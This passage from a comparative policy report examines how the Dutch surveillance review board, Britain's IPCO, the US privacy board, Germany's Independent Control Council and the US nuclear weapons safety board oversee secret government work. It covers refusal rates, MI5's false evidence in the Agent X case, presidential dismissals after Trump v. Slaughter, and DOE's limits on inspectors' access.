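But technical knowledge doesn't prevent every mistake. In another MIVD case, the board refused a request after misunderstanding its scope and how the service would reduce the data it collected. The defence minister appealed, and in May 2025 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, told the board to decide again using the correct facts.

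### The services' complaint about speed

The minister could appeal only because of a temporary law, which came about because the intelligence services were frustrated with prior review. The services said that hackers working for foreign states could switch servers faster than a Dutch service could get permission to follow them. A group might attack through a rented server in one country today and through a stranger's hijacked computer tomorrow. If the service has to request permission for each new machine, it may lose track of the group while it waits.

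They also thought the rule on narrow targeting was too rigid for internet cables. A service can't easily tell which streams of traffic matter until it has looked at some of them, but it needs permission to look. The services gained the power to tap cables in May 2018 but only began targeted collection for investigations in 2023.

Dutch ministers proposed a bill to replace some prior checks with supervision during operations. The board's technical member, Bert Hubert, resigned over the bill in September 2022, objecting that it would remove much of the board's advance scrutiny and leave little for a technical member to do.

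The Temporary Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024, mainly covers investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. It ended the board's prior review of some uses of the services' powers. In some of these areas, the CTIVD, a separate body that inspects the services, can now make binding decisions during or after an operation. The services no longer have to justify each stream of cable traffic they sample under the act, and in 2025 they sampled more widely than before. Ministers can appeal to the Council of State if the board refuses a request under the act.

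The board's figures give some support to the complaint about rigidity, but less to the claim that ordinary review was slow. In 2025 the board dealt with about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's approval. A week could still be too long if the hackers have moved by then, and the emergency procedure requires another request for each new server. But the services used the Temporary Act for only 70 requests that year, 1.5% of the total. They may still be adapting to it, since the board expects more such requests in 2026.

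The new appeal process has also delayed decisions in several operations. The board used to explain only why it had refused a request. It now writes out every legal element of the decision in case a minister appeals, which takes more staff time.

In one case, a service asked to extend a long-running operation under the Temporary Act, and the board expected to refuse. The board suggested that the service apply under the ordinary law instead, so that the operation would not be interrupted during a possible appeal. The service did so, and the board immediately approved the new request while refusing the original one. The board was concerned about national security and may well have been right, but here reviewing a request came close to helping with it. The case also added a refusal to the annual total, even though the operation never stopped.

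Hubert's fear about the technical role has only partly come true. The board can still refuse some requests under the Temporary Act for technical reasons, as it did with the hacking request that didn't describe its risks. All three of the board's refusals under the act in 2025 concerned the MIVD.

Nobody yet has good evidence on whether the law works. In December 2025 ministers sent parliament the Dutch government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), a review the services had carried out themselves. According to the Dutch government's reply (2026), members of the liberal party D66 asked why the minister expected good results when neither oversight body had been able to give a full picture.

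A permanent replacement for the main intelligence law is due in summer 2028. The board and the CTIVD want the new law to merge them into one body with binding powers, and the government appears to have agreed, although the details are unsettled. The current main law doesn't expressly let the two share their findings, while the Temporary Act does. A merger would help inspectors tell reviewers how earlier operations turned out. It would also make the Dutch system more like the British one, including the risk that inspectors go easy on their colleagues' approvals.

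### Why the Dutch board refuses more

The Dutch refusal rate for 2025 is about 25 times the British rate for 2024. Much of that difference comes from how each country counts incomplete requests. The Dutch board often rules such a request unlawful, and the service then submits a better one. A British commissioner can ask a question and wait for a revised application, which then counts as an approval.

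| | British commissioners, 2024 | British communications data staff, 2024 | Dutch board, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | About 7,200 | 320,539 | 4,615 |
| Refused | 13 (0.18%) | 65 (0.02%) | 206 (4.5%) |
| Queried or returned | 93 (1.3%) | 29,129 (9.1%) | Not published |
| Refused with no later approval | Not published | Not published | 60 (1.3%) |

The Dutch board later approved revised versions of nearly 70% of the requests it had refused. The remaining 60 refusals are 1.3% of all Dutch requests, which is about seven times the British refusal rate rather than 25 times. Adding Britain's 93 queries to its 13 refusals gives at most 1.5% of British requests. The Dutch refusal rate, including requests later approved, is about three times that. But this comparison leaves out Dutch queries, because the board also asks questions before some rulings and doesn't publish how many.

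Some rulings against the services result from poorly prepared requests. The board classed just over a quarter of its 2025 rulings against the AIVD, and about 15% of those against the MIVD, as avoidable, for instance because the service had left out required information or forgotten to mention a safeguard. The board partly blamed a decision, mainly by the AIVD, to do less internal legal checking.

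Comparing 2024 with 2025 is useful because the board had the same members and mostly applied the same law, yet refusals rose by 47. Between about 30 and 55 of the 2025 refusals were avoidable, so careless requests could explain most of the rise if there were few of them in 2024. The board also saw more disputes over bulk data and people who weren't suspects, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of it.

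The legal standard seems to explain less of the difference in refusals than one might expect. Both countries test necessity and proportionality, and proportionality was the most common Dutch ground for refusal. But the Dutch board also has an explicit rule on narrow targeting, which was the second most common ground, and its formal requirements give it more reasons to refuse. British commissioners might approve some of the requests refused on these additional grounds, or have the applicant fix them first.

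Expertise is the hardest explanation to test. The hacking case shows that it can change a result, but not how often it does. The two bodies' caseloads also differ, since British commissioners review police warrants in ordinary criminal investigations as well. Planting the same defective requests with both bodies, as inspectors could do in the American court, would show which one catches more.

### What MI5 did with the data afterwards

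Approving a warrant in advance can't ensure that the agency later handles the data as it promised. In February 2019 MI5 told IPCO about serious problems in one of its computer systems. Staff had been storing material collected under warrants without reliable controls on who copied it or how long they kept it.

British law allows these warrants only if such safeguards exist, and the commissioners had approved them on the understanding that they did. Sir Adrian Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, sent inspectors in and couldn't reconcile what MI5 had told the commissioners with what it had long known. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies, ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully for years. It also found that the Home Office had failed to make adequate inquiries while approving more warrants.

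The double lock hadn't caught any of this, because both the minister and the judge relied on the same assurances. Once IPCO knew about the problem, it could require stricter conditions from MI5 before approving new warrants. But the inspectors didn't know where to look until MI5 reported the problem.

In 2023, inspectors found another storage problem when they told MI5 and GCHQ to check their laptops, tablets and USB sticks. Both agencies were missing a considerable number of devices, some of which may have held top secret material. Most of the missing devices were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO attributed the losses to poor systems for tracking who had each device, and the agencies have since tightened their procedures.

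### The draft that IPCO changed

Commissioners don't approve MI5's ordinary use of informants in advance, so the double lock couldn't have prevented MI5's most damaging recent failure. That failure involved an informant known as Agent X, a violent neo-Nazi who abused his girlfriend. In 2020 a senior MI5 officer told the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone that X worked for MI5, hoping to stop a story about X. MI5's public policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is an informant.

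In January 2022 the government went to court to stop the BBC from identifying X. A senior MI5 officer gave false evidence that MI5 had kept to its policy. The High Court later recorded that MI5 repeated the claim and added more detail when the special advocates asked about it. MI5 also relied on the false account when X's former girlfriend, known as Beth, brought a claim against it. Official secrecy about X's role kept important evidence from her.

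IPCO's inspectors began examining the case in 2022, after the BBC reported X's abuse. They found serious failings in how MI5 had managed him and required immediate changes. They also worked out from MI5's records that MI5 had told the BBC about X, and said so in a draft report. MI5 denied it, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*. Leveson replied in December 2023 that the inspectors were entitled to their conclusion and that MI5 had produced no documents to support its denial.

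MI5 didn't back down, and IPCO changed its report. The final version, in March 2024, said MI5 had kept to its policy. It also claimed, wrongly, that De Simone's witness statement confirmed this. IPCO later said that MI5 had misled it into removing the correct finding, and that the line about the witness statement reflected IPCO's own interpretation.

IPCO's inspectors found out that MI5 was misleading them, but the office then accepted MI5's word over MI5's own records. This is a clear case of deference, even though the office had expert inspectors, legal powers and a strong-minded judge in charge. De Simone could have told the inspectors what happened on the calls, although asking him might have meant revealing that X was an informant. The BBC heard about IPCO's report only in 2025.

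After the BBC challenged the false account in late 2024, MI5 apologised to the High Court and blamed mistakes, poor memories and bad record-keeping. But its new witness statements didn't mention IPCO's investigation, and the judge learned of it only after making MI5 hand over another secret document. The BBC's *How MI5 piled falsehood on falsehood in the case of neo-Nazi spy* reports that the court later called MI5's explanations "deficient". In July 2025 the court concluded that MI5 had misled it, the tribunal, IPCO and the special advocates, according to Starmer's statement to Parliament, *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025).

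The prime minister then ordered a new investigation and, as the court had recommended, gave it to IPCO. Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led it. IPCO had the access and expertise, but the events under investigation included its own change of mind. Goldring's team had still examined many documents by December 2025 that neither the High Court nor the tribunal had received, according to IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025).

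The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *BETH v Security Service* (2025) had recorded that the officer was authorized to tell De Simone about X, but Goldring found that nobody had properly authorized it, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). The officer had always known what he had said and didn't report it, and others in MI5 also knew that MI5 had broken its policy. MI5's lawyers had assumed that everyone contributing to its witness statements understood the duty of candour, and hadn't explained it.

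Goldring also found that one senior officer had repeatedly lied, according to a summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026). The firm noted that courts might consider contempt proceedings. MI5 has apologised to Beth and paid her compensation, and its director general has started a programme of changes that IPCO will monitor. In July 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5, according to CP24's *MI5 lied to courts about a neo-Nazi informer* (2026).

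A rule for disputed findings might have saved the inspectors' draft. IPCO could refuse to withdraw a finding that was based on an agency's files unless the agency produced records that contradicted it. In the meantime, IPCO could print the agency's denial alongside the finding. More powers wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the inspectors already had the right answer.

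## Terms of office and removal at the US privacy board and the German control council

British and Dutch reviewers can be reappointed, so they may worry that a refusal late in their term will hurt their chances. Germany tries to remove this pressure by giving the judges on its Independent Control Council a single twelve-year term. Members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) serve six-year terms, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, leaving the board with too few people to act.

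### A board that can read secrets but can't forbid anything

Congress created the US privacy board in 2004 to check whether counterterrorism measures respect privacy and civil liberties. At first the board was part of the president's office, and he could dismiss its members at any time. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 after the White House made extensive changes to the board's first report to Congress. Later that year Congress made the board an independent agency within the executive branch.

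The president nominates the US privacy board's five members and the Senate confirms them. Their terms end in different years, and no more than three of them can belong to the same party. Only the chair works full time, but the board has its own staff. Members and staff can read agencies' classified files, though they need the attorney general's help to subpoena documents from a private company. The board can publish what it finds and recommend changes, but it can't stop a programme.

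Its best-known investigation concerned the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. A group of senators asked for it after the Snowden leak in June 2013. In January 2014, three of the five members concluded that Section 215 had never authorized the programme. They gave four main reasons:

- The records had no connection to a particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- If nearly every call record in the country counted as "relevant" to an investigation, the word would no longer limit anything.
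- The orders made companies hand over new records every day, while the statute covered records they already had.
- The statute let the FBI obtain records for its own investigations, but these records went to the NSA.

The board also examined the cases that officials cited as successes and found none in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

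The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, had both worked in the Justice Department. They thought the government's reading of the statute was reasonable and would have kept the programme but added safeguards.

Fourteen surveillance court judges had approved the same programme, but the board had more time than they did and no applicant waiting for an order. It could also ask whether the programme worked, which the judges had mostly taken on trust. Sixteen months later, the Second Circuit rejected the government's reading of "relevant", vindicating much of the majority's legal argument. But the NSA continued the programme until November 2015, when a new law took effect. The board could have investigated from August 2012, when it first had enough members to act, but it did so only after the leak.

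In September 2023 the board's three Democratic members recommended that agencies searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages get the surveillance court's approval before reading the results. Officials in the Biden administration opposed this, according to The Independent's *A key US government surveillance tool should face new limits*. In both 2014 and 2023, the majority criticized a programme that a president of its own party was defending. This is fairly good evidence that the board was independent, even though its members had no explicit protection from dismissal.

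### Silence through empty seats

The board needs a quorum of three active members to act, as EPIC (2025) noted. Without a quorum, it can't open or close a project, but its staff can continue work the members have already approved, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

The board has often lacked a quorum. The 2007 law ended the old members' terms in January 2008, and the Senate confirmed no replacements until August 2012. The telephone-records programme ran throughout those four and a half years. The board lost its quorum again from early 2017 to October 2018, and for several months before February 2022. Slow nominations and confirmations caused these gaps without any president dismissing a member.

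The board faced another gap when Trump returned to office. Chair Sharon Bradford Franklin's term had expired in January 2024, and she could stay only one more year unless President Biden renominated her. The Brennan Center and 15 other organizations urged him to renominate her. By January 2025 one Republican seat was also empty, so her departure would leave three members.

### The dismissals and the lawsuit

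On 21 January 2025, a White House personnel official emailed the Democratic members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. Trump had nominated both in 2018. Neither resigned, and the White House removed them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) counts Franklin as a third dismissal, which left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member.

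The White House gave no reason for the dismissals. LeBlanc and Felten argued in court that the sole purpose was to deny the board a quorum, so that Congress and the public wouldn't learn how the administration treated privacy. Nobody has proved that motive, but the dismissals did leave the board without a quorum.

The lawsuit went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the telephone-records programme in 2009 when he sat on the surveillance court. The board's statute doesn't say that a president needs a reason to dismiss a member, but in May 2025 Walton held that it implied this. According to the National Law Review, he reasoned that Congress had given a board of independent experts the job of reviewing the government's counterterrorism policies, and that members couldn't do this job if the president could remove them at will.

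Walton's ruling gave the board a quorum again, at least on paper, but three appeals judges suspended the ruling 41 days later, on 1 July, in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They said Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power of removal. The Supreme Court had occasionally inferred a limit from a statute, but only for bodies that decide cases, such as a commission that ruled on war claims in the 1950s, and the privacy board only analyses and advises. The judges also gave no weight to the lost quorum, because the Supreme Court had recently let other dismissals stand despite the same argument.

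Both sides find support in the 2007 rewrite of the statute. The members point out that Congress deleted the words saying they served at the president's "pleasure" and gave them fixed, staggered terms, according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). The Justice Department answered that the statute contains no clear protection against removal and that it was implausible that Congress had created one in 2007, as MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports. Congress probably wanted the members to be independent, but it could have said so in one sentence and has not added one in the many years since.

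### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a larger one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The larger case concerned Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Unlike the privacy board's statute, the FTC's had a for-cause removal rule, which allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct.

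The Supreme Court struck that rule down by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

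The majority didn't fully define executive power, but it said that an agency uses such power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing regulations, deciding cases or suing. The privacy board does none of these things, so its members can argue that *Slaughter* doesn't apply to them. But the board sits in the executive branch and its members have no superior except the president, which may be enough for a court that wants the president to control the whole branch.

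Other dismissed officials have since lost in court. In October the Supreme Court refused to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had removed from the National Labor Relations Board. She had argued that her board worked more like a court than the FTC did (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*, 2026). A trial judge also relied on *Slaughter* in rejecting a transport safety official's claim that Trump had dismissed him because he is Black (Hoff, *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*, 2026). The one clear exception is the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld its governors' protection from removal on the same day as *Slaughter*, citing the central bank's distinct history.

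The privacy board's members returned to the appeals court on 17 November 2026. Their lawyer again relied on Congress's decisions to move the board out of the president's office and delete the old wording, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The court hadn't ruled by early December.

The board has too little power to qualify for implied protection from removal, which courts have reserved for bodies that decide cases. But if Congress gave it cases to decide, the board would be using what *Slaughter* calls executive power, and even protection written into the statute would probably fail. The members' best hope is that the appeals court reads the 2007 changes in their favor and then finds that *Slaughter* does not apply to a purely advisory board.

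A court victory would come too late to return Felten to the board, because his term expired on 29 January 2025 and the statute let him stay for at most one more year. LeBlanc could still return because his term runs until January 2028, but he and the one member who kept her seat would be one short of a quorum.

### What the staff can still publish

Just before Congress was due to vote on Section 702 in April 2026, the board's staff published a detailed report on the programme. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) welcomed it as a strong case for renewal. The blog cites a finding that the FBI followed the latest rules on searches for Americans 98.5% of the time. The staff also worried that the rules might be discouraging agents from making legitimate searches.

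The staff report gave the public a lot of information that only people with clearances could have collected, but it couldn't include members' votes. In 2023 readers could see that three members wanted court approval for searches, that their colleagues disagreed, and why. The staff report has no named dissenters, and the staff who wrote it work for an agency whose leaders the president has just dismissed. *Slaughter* left it unclear how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, so the staff may not have very secure jobs either.

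The Justice Department's inspector general was more cautious about the FBI. In October 2025 he found that its auditing office was understaffed and that the FBI was folding it into another division. He couldn't conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past", according to IBTimes UK. Sixteen days after the surveillance court's secret ruling on similar filters, the privacy board's staff described one FBI filtering tool as now under control. The staff might not have been able to discuss that ruling even if they had read it.

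### What Germany's Constitutional Court required

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepts foreigners' communications abroad. Under a 2016 law, the federal cabinet appointed a part-time panel of two judges and a federal prosecutor to review some of this work. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists challenged the law. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in their favour, holding that the German constitution protects foreigners abroad from German surveillance too.

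People abroad almost never discover that the BND is reading their messages, so they can't sue. The court reasoned that independent oversight has to make up for this. That oversight must include a court-like body that can make binding decisions on whether surveillance is lawful, and inspectors who can check any part of the process on their own initiative.

The court then said that, to be independent in practice, these overseers needed their own budget and control over their staff and procedures. The members of the court-like body had to work full time, serve long terms and be as independent as judges. Experienced judges should have a large say, but the court also wanted other expertise, including technical knowledge.

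Overseers also had to have full access to the files. Intelligence services usually promise foreign partners not to pass their information to third parties, and they sometimes use this promise to keep overseers out, as in France. The court told Germany to arrange its cooperation with foreign partners so that its services couldn't use the promise to block oversight.

### The council that parliament built

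Parliament passed a new BND law in 2021, and the Independent Control Council started work in January 2022. Its court-like part has six members, who must come from Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases or its highest administrative court. The presidents of those courts propose candidates, and the Bundestag's intelligence oversight panel elects them.

When the BND's president orders strategic surveillance, the council's judges review the order before it takes effect. If they find it unlawful, it lapses. In an emergency, one judge can make a provisional decision. The council's other part inspects the BND's work afterwards. If the inspectors object to something and the BND won't fix it, they can ask the judges for a binding decision. Britain's IPCO, by contrast, ended up negotiating with MI5 over its inspectors' correct finding about Agent X.

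| | US privacy board | German council's judges |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five, at most three from one party | Six, from two top federal courts |
| Term | Six years, renewable | Twelve years, once only |
| Selection | President nominates, Senate confirms | Court presidents propose, parliamentary panel elects |
| Protection from removal | None written in the statute | Similar to that of judges |
| Power | Reports and recommends | Can block surveillance in advance |

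Germany's design also has weaknesses. Nobody at the council has the job of arguing against the BND, whereas in Sweden the privacy representative can do so. The council works in secret and reports to a parliamentary panel that normally meets behind closed doors, so outsiders can't check the council's reasoning.

Recruitment is also difficult because the two courts have only about 200 judges between them, and a candidate has to leave one of the most respected jobs in German law. The rule also keeps engineers out of the judges' seats, despite the Constitutional Court's interest in technical knowledge. Engineers can work on the council's staff but, unlike the technical member of the Dutch board, they can't vote.

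### When one overseer shuts out another

A strong council can also give an agency a reason to refuse other overseers. In December 2023 and January 2024, Germany's data protection commissioner asked to see the orders behind some of the BND's hacking operations abroad. The BND refused, saying that only the Control Council could review whether those orders were lawful. The commissioner filed an objection with the Federal Chancellery, which supervises the BND, but the Chancellery sided with the BND.

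In March 2026 the Federal Administrative Court held that the commissioner couldn't sue for access to information from the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. According to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*, the court didn't decide where the council's responsibilities end and the commissioner's begin.

This seems like a loss, even if the council is excellent, because a second reader of the same orders might notice something its judges had missed or wrongly approved, as watchdogs did in Canada.

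The German government now wants to expand the council's duties, partly because of a Constitutional Court ruling in October 2024. The court found that another review panel, the G10 Commission, was inadequate because its members were only part-time volunteers. It gave parliament until the end of 2026 to fix this.

On 12 August 2026 the cabinet adopted a bill that includes the council's first separate statute, according to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*. Under the bill, the BND could disable the infrastructure of hackers linked to foreign states, or sabotage weapons facilities, if certain threats existed and the council approved. The council's judges would then authorize physical and digital attacks as well as surveillance, and would need to understand what might go wrong in an operation that nobody can undo.

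The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a civil rights group that helped bring the 2020 case, argues that the draft expands the BND's tasks considerably and defines the relevant threats too vaguely. It also objects that the reform would take power away from the data protection commissioner.

### What each rule prevents

A member who can't be reappointed has less reason to please whoever makes the appointments. The member may still want another job afterwards, but this matters less for a senior judge who will retire at the end of a twelve-year term. Part-time members are protected in a different way, because they don't depend on the salary. LeBlanc and Felten told Walton that they earned more from their other work than from the board. But a long term also protects a member who turns out to be lazy or too trusting, and Germany could have to keep such a member for a decade.

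Staggered terms are meant to keep one government from choosing every member, but they are less effective when terms are short. On a five-seat board with six-year terms, one seat opens in five of every six years, so a president can fill three or four seats, a majority, in a single four-year term. If terms lasted twelve years and seats opened at even intervals, the same president would fill one or two. At the privacy board, the limit of three members from one party probably limits a president's influence more than the staggering does.

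A for-cause removal rule stops a government from punishing a member for an unwelcome report, but only if a court will enforce it before the member's term ends. Felten won his case in May 2025 but still lost the rest of his time on the board. In the United States, Congress probably can't now give such protection to an executive body with the German council's power to block operations. The surveillance court's judges have protection anyway because they keep their lifetime posts as federal judges.

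Members of an advisory board might also be safer from removal if the board were in the legislative branch. The president can't dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, who serves a single fifteen-year term. But intelligence agencies have often resisted that office's audits, so a board in the same branch might have less access to their information.

The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as one way for Congress to limit presidential control after *Slaughter*. If the Senate refuses to confirm a president's nominees, an agency left without a quorum can't issue the rules the president wants. For a watchdog, a quorum rule has the opposite effect, because a government that dislikes scrutiny benefits when the watchdog can't act. Even without the dismissals, the privacy board would have lost its quorum when Felten's extra year ended in January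 2026, unless the Senate had confirmed someone new.

Abolishing the quorum would be risky because the one remaining member could then publish findings in the whole board's name. A better rule might let the remaining members and staff open investigations and publish under their own names, while keeping the quorum for official recommendations. Members could also stay until their successors arrive, with no time limit. This would stop a president from emptying the board by nominating nobody. Neither rule would stop him from dismissing members, and the second would also let him keep a friendly member for years.

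### The democratic objection

The appeals judges who suspended Walton's ruling worried about accountability. Voters choose a president to run the executive branch, and if he can't dismiss officials within it, voters can't hold him responsible for what those officials do. This is a serious objection to protecting an agency that fines companies or writes regulations. It's a much weaker objection to protecting the privacy board, which makes no decisions for the president. He can ignore all its recommendations, as long as he is willing to do so in public. Protecting the board arguably gives voters more control, because they learn about programmes that would otherwise stay secret.

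The objection has more force against the German council, because six judges whom nobody can vote out can stop an operation that an elected government wants. Defenders of the council can answer that the judges decide only whether an operation is lawful. Parliament wrote the law, its members elected the judges, and a majority can change the rules if it dislikes their rulings. But that answer depends on how precise the law is. If the 2026 reform defines the threats as vaguely as its critics say, the judges will in practice be deciding how much danger justifies an act of sabotage, which is as much a political judgement as a legal one.

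## A technical safety board with classified access at US nuclear weapons sites

Members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) must be experts in nuclear safety. The board's engineers inspect the sites where the United States makes and maintains nuclear weapons, but the board can't give orders. Germany's control council, by contrast, may soon have to decide whether an act of sabotage is too dangerous to allow, although none of its judges is an engineer.

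The safety board's secret material is also easier to check than a surveillance judge's. The board reads design data and accident analyses for a building, and its staff can often walk through the building and look, while a judge can't go and check an agency's description of a suspect.

### Why Congress wanted outside engineers

The Department of Energy (DOE) both operates the weapons sites and regulates their safety. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the government kept independent inspectors out during the Cold War to maximize weapons production, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* recounts that press reports of contaminated air, soil and water led Congress to investigate in the 1980s. Congress created the board in September 1988. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety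 Board*, by DOE official Sosson (2026), also cites growing concern at the time about how well the department was protecting workers and the public.

The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) allows no more than three members from the same party, and none can work for DOE or its contractors or have a significant financial relationship with them. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose. All five members are technical experts, compared with one on the Dutch board.

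Members serve five-year terms. A member can serve a second term only if the Senate confirmed them more than two years into the first, so anyone who takes up a seat on time serves only one term. This largely removes the hope of reappointment, as in Germany, but the membership rules contain nothing about protection from dismissal.

The board can employ up to 130 people, down from 150 before 2014, and can station inspectors permanently at any defence nuclear site. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, and set reporting requirements that bind the Energy Secretary, even for classified information. Before DOE builds a new plant, the board reviews the design and recommends changes. But by law, nothing the board does, or fails to do, may delay construction.

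### From a staff finding to the Secretary's answer

The board's main tool is a formal recommendation. The procedure, set out in the U.S. Code and summarized in DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations*, works like this:

1. Staff engineers find a problem, for instance by reading a plant's accident analysis or inspecting its equipment, and take it to the members.
2. The members, who have one vote each, decide whether to pursue it. If they do, the board sends the Energy Secretary a draft at least 30 days before issuing the recommendation.
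3. The board issues the recommendation and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public then has 30 days to comment.
4. The Secretary has 45 days from publication, unless the board allows more, to accept or reject all or part of it in writing.
5. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board can stand by the recommendation or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and report them to Congress.
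6. The Secretary has 90 days to produce a plan for carrying out whatever he has accepted.

Even if everyone meets these deadlines, about five and a half months can pass between the draft and the plan. The Secretary can say no, but has to give reasons that other engineers can read and criticize.

Recommendation 2019-2, about the tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, shows what can happen after a refusal. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes nuclear weapons more powerful. Tritium gas becomes much more dangerous when it burns, because it turns into radioactive water vapour, which people absorb far more easily. The board worried that a severe accident, such as an earthquake that starts a fire, could give large doses of radiation to people working nearby on the site.

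DOE rejected the recommendation but still had to account for its progress on the problem. In October 2023 the board used its other power and required DOE to provide a report and briefing every year on how it was upgrading safety systems and finishing its analysis of the hazard. This worked only while DOE cooperated. The DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July 2026 that DOE had missed the report due on 4 April.

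Accepted recommendations can also stall. DOE produced a plan for Recommendation 2020-1, on its nuclear safety rules, but by July 2026 the board was still waiting for some of the promised work. According to AllGov's older profile, DOE had never formally rejected a recommendation. Like the surveillance court's approval rate, that record is weak evidence of influence, because it doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problems.

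### What engineers can find for themselves

DOE runs a laboratory about 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert, where scientists set off conventional explosives next to nuclear material, in amounts and shapes that can't start a self-sustaining chain reaction. People have known since at least 1989 that geological faults run through the tunnels, but the board wrote to the Energy Secretary in 2024 that nobody had evaluated whether the faults could still move in an earthquake.

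The board's staff went underground and found rock surfaces that had slid past each other in many places, sometimes by more than the 17-foot height of the tunnel, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab*. Their main worry is that an earthquake could topple equipment onto an experiment and set it off, releasing radioactive material. DOE replied in December 2024 that it planned to investigate. When the engineers presented their findings at a seismology conference in 2026, the board said DOE had taken no substantive action.

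None of the courts in the earlier cases could have done this. The judges who approved surveillance of Carter Page depended on what the FBI had put in the file, while the board's geologists and engineers could examine the rock themselves. They needed permission to enter the tunnels and enough expertise to understand what they saw, but they didn't need DOE to admit that anything was wrong.

The board can also publish a lot without giving away weapons secrets. On 28 October 2026, radioactive material caught fire inside a sealed safety box at Savannah River's laboratory while workers were recovering a rare type of plutonium. A month later the board released a one-page report, which La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* describes. The workers had been handling far more material than before. The extinguisher failed to put out the fire and released chemicals that irritated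 a worker's skin and eyes. Some emergency responders couldn't get through security because their badges lacked the right designations.

Tests found no radioactive contamination, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme, said there was never any risk to the public. The board hadn't prevented the fire, but because the report was made public, other sites can now check their extinguishers and badges.

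### Order 140.1

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for how its staff should deal with the board. The order sharply limited the board's access to contractors, who do most of the work at the sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuke Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at DOE Weapons Sites* (2018). It also let DOE withhold drafts and internal deliberations. DOE claimed in the order that it could decide which sites, people and information fell within the board's authority. The board held a public hearing that August, and the deputy energy secretary's assurances didn't convince it.

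Congress took the board's side. In December 2019 it limited the Secretary's power to refuse access, and the law now says that:

- the Secretary must give "prompt and unfettered access" to the sites, people and information that the board considers necessary,
- the Secretary can refuse access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties,
- the board must report to Congress every six months on the written requests that the Secretary has denied, and
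- the board may not publish protected deliberative material, a rule that would be pointless if the board weren't allowed to see any.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found that the 2018 order had wrongly claimed authority for DOE to decide what access the board should have. DOE replaced the order, and in 2022 DOE and the board signed an access agreement that Congress had told them to negotiate. DOE did not deny the board any access in the first half of that year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022). In July 2025 the DNFSB (2025) again reported no denials.

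### The same argument in 2026

The dispute resumed within months. From October 2025, a growing number of the staff's requests went unanswered, and in early 2026 NNSA began withdrawing access the board had had for years. On 10 March, two senior DOE officials told the department's site managers to withhold anything they thought might be outside the board's authority and to send such requests to headquarters.

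Their memo, which the DNFSB (2026) attached to a letter of protest in April, gives DOE's side. Site managers had complained that the board's staff were asking for more than the law allows. The board only advises, has no authority over non-nuclear buildings, and has no role in the safety of the weapons themselves. DOE also wanted to keep advice to the president and the Secretary confidential, so it told its staff not to share draft safety standards.

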